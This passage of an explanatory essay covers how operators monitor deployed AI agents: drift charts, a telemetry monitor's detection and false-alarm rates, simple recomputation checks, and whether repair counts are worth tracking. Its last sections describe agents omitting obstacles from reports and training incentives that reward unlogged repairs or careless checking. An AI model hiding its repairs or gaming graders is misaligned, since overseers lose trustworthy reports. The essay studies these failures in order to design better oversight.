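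The normal level has to stay fixed until someone has a reason to change it. If the operator recalculates it every month from the previous month's data, monthly repairs could rise by one each month, from 40 to 52 over a year, and might never trigger an alarm.

Users can also cause an increase by giving the agent harder work. The Codex team found that its users were connecting more tools over time and advised them to keep their setups simple. Running the same reference tasks every day helps separate this effect from a decline in the agent.

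A single chart for all traffic can hide a problem that affects only part of it, like the misrouting that hardly affected Google's cloud. After the Codex team began linking complaints to the hardware that produced each answer, it tested each type of hardware separately, found that some older machines performed slightly worse, and removed them. But more charts mean more false alarms. If ten independent charts each raise a false alarm every two years, together they will raise one about every ten weeks.

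### What telemetry monitors catch

Dubey's monitors apply the cumulative-sum method within a single run. They use measurements of each step, such as which tool the agent called, whether the call failed, how long it took and a numerical summary of the text. A small network learns from healthy runs to predict the next step's measurements. The monitors add up the network's prediction errors separately for each kind of measurement, so that a change in one doesn't get lost in an average. This takes less than a millisecond per step, far less time than asking another language model.

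Dubey collected 2,823 runs with several agent frameworks. Most used small models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and some used Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the agents were weak by late 2026 standards. The table shows the share of injected problems that the main monitor detected in each dataset.

| Problem | Share detected |
|---|---|
| The agent repeats itself | 48% to 100% |
| Tool errors pile up | 17% to 100% |
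| The agent suddenly pursues a different goal | 66% to 86% in four of five datasets |
| A tool returns malformed data | 5% to 50% |
| A tool returns the wrong document | 0% to 20% |

The monitor worked best when a problem changed what the agent did. Adding measurements of the content, such as whether a search result is relevant to the query, raised detection of content problems from 28% to 59%. Measurements of this kind can't catch a wrong number that looks plausible, because such a number leaves them all within their normal ranges.

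The monitor also needs time to accumulate evidence. On another research group's benchmark, with false alarms limited to 5%, it detected only about 5% of failed runs. Of all the failed runs, 61% ended within three steps of the decisive error.

Natural failures were harder to catch than injected ones. Of the 30 runs without injected faults, 11 failed. Seven of these stopped without an answer, and a five-line program that checks for an empty ending caught all seven. The monitors caught one of three invented counts. Even after Dubey adjusted the monitors to these runs, they raised false alarms in 36% of healthy runs.

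A monitor trained on one model does not work on another. After training on Qwen 2.5, the monitor could not tell good runs of Llama 3.1 from bad ones and raised an alarm in 75% of the good ones. Retraining on Llama fixed this. An operator therefore has to collect new runs after each model update and check that they are healthy. If the new model already makes more errors and repairs them, the monitor will learn to treat those errors as normal.

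Simple checks did better than the monitor where the right answer could be recalculated. One check recalculated the agent's total from the data its tools had returned, and another confirmed that the agent had made every call the task required. Together they caught 96% of failures, with no false alarms in 63 correct runs. The monitor caught 54%, with 11 false alarms. On 120 later runs, the unchanged checks caught 93% of failures, again with no false alarms. But they work only for tasks with a known structure, and they cannot detect errors in the data.

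The false alarms would be a serious problem in ordinary use. Nearly half of the runs in this test failed. If only 1% of 10,000 runs failed, a monitor with the same rates would catch 54 failures and raise about 1,700 false alarms, so only 3% of its alarms would be correct. A chart of its alarms per day could still be useful, because a lasting increase indicates a change even if most of the alarms are false.

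### Do repaired errors matter if the results are right?

One objection is that users need right answers and have no reason to care how many errors an agent made along the way. Trying something and correcting it often takes the least effort. For example, preventing every mistyped command could take more work than letting the agent fix it in the next step. Experience with hardware partly supports this objection, since most memory modules with corrected errors kept working. An operator who regularly compares results with the ground truth also already knows the agent's current failure rate.

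Whether repaired errors matter for future failures depends mostly on how often repair stops working. Versions A and B both fail in 0.1% of tasks with repair, but without it A fails in 2% and B in 8%. If repair is down for one hour a year, their average failure rates remain practically equal. If it is down 2% of the time, they rise to 0.14% for A and 0.26% for B. An operator with good evidence that repair almost never stops can reasonably ignore the difference between the two versions.

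Such evidence is hard to get when people do not know what a repair mechanism is doing. Anthropic's engineers deliberately removed the December workaround without knowing that it was masking another bug. They could not have predicted this from any record of past outages.

Repairs can also be dangerous. When Codex deletes a file to recreate it, the result is usually right, but if something interrupts the agent between the two steps, the file is lost. A count of successful results would include every time the agent took this risk and no harm followed.

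This gives engineers a reason to investigate when the number of repaired errors rises, when repairs begin to use up the available time or money, or when a repair puts data at risk. It doesn't require them to fix the cause of every repaired error.

### Would counting repairs teach systems to hide them?

Another objection is that a count of repairs will stop being accurate once people use it to judge systems. Agents already fail to mention obstacles they noticed, and a penalty for repairs would give them one more reason to do so. Jarmak warns that a substitute measure can keep improving after real quality has peaked.

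This incentive can be strong. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors in 1,000 tasks. If it checks its work carefully, it repairs 90 of them and delivers 10 wrong results. If it checks half as often, it repairs 45 and delivers 55 wrong results. In training, it earns one point for each result that a grader accepts and loses a fixed penalty for each repair.

| | Careful agent | Careless agent | Penalty above which carelessness pays |
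|---|---|---|---|
| Grader catches every wrong result | 990 points − 90 penalties | 945 points − 45 penalties | 1 point |
| Grader accepts 80% of wrong results | 998 points − 90 penalties | 989 points − 45 penalties | 0.2 points |

A penalty of half a point per repair still favours the careful agent with a perfect grader, but favours the careless one with the weaker grader. If the repair count comes from the agent's own reports, any penalty favours an agent that makes repairs without reporting them.

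This is a good argument against penalising repairs, but a weaker one against counting them. The operator can take the count from the harness, which the model does not write, and keep it out of training and engineering teams' targets. Rewards can depend on independently checked results, with an extra penalty for wrong results presented as right.

Seeded errors can show whether the count of logged repairs is still accurate. Suppose an agent is given the same 50 seeded errors every month and always delivers correct results. If the log contains 48 repairs of these errors one month and 30 the next, the agent is probably making more repairs that the log does not record. A fall in the count for ordinary tasks would then not be evidence of fewer errors.

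Some pressure towards hidden repairs will remain even without an explicit penalty for repairs. Companies want agents that finish quickly and cheaply, and every visible repair takes time and money. Choosing the version with the fewest logged repairs also favours versions whose repairs do not reach the log. Hidden repairs that take extra steps or extra reasoning still show up on the cost chart, but compensation between the layers of a network happens during the normal calculation and adds no cost.
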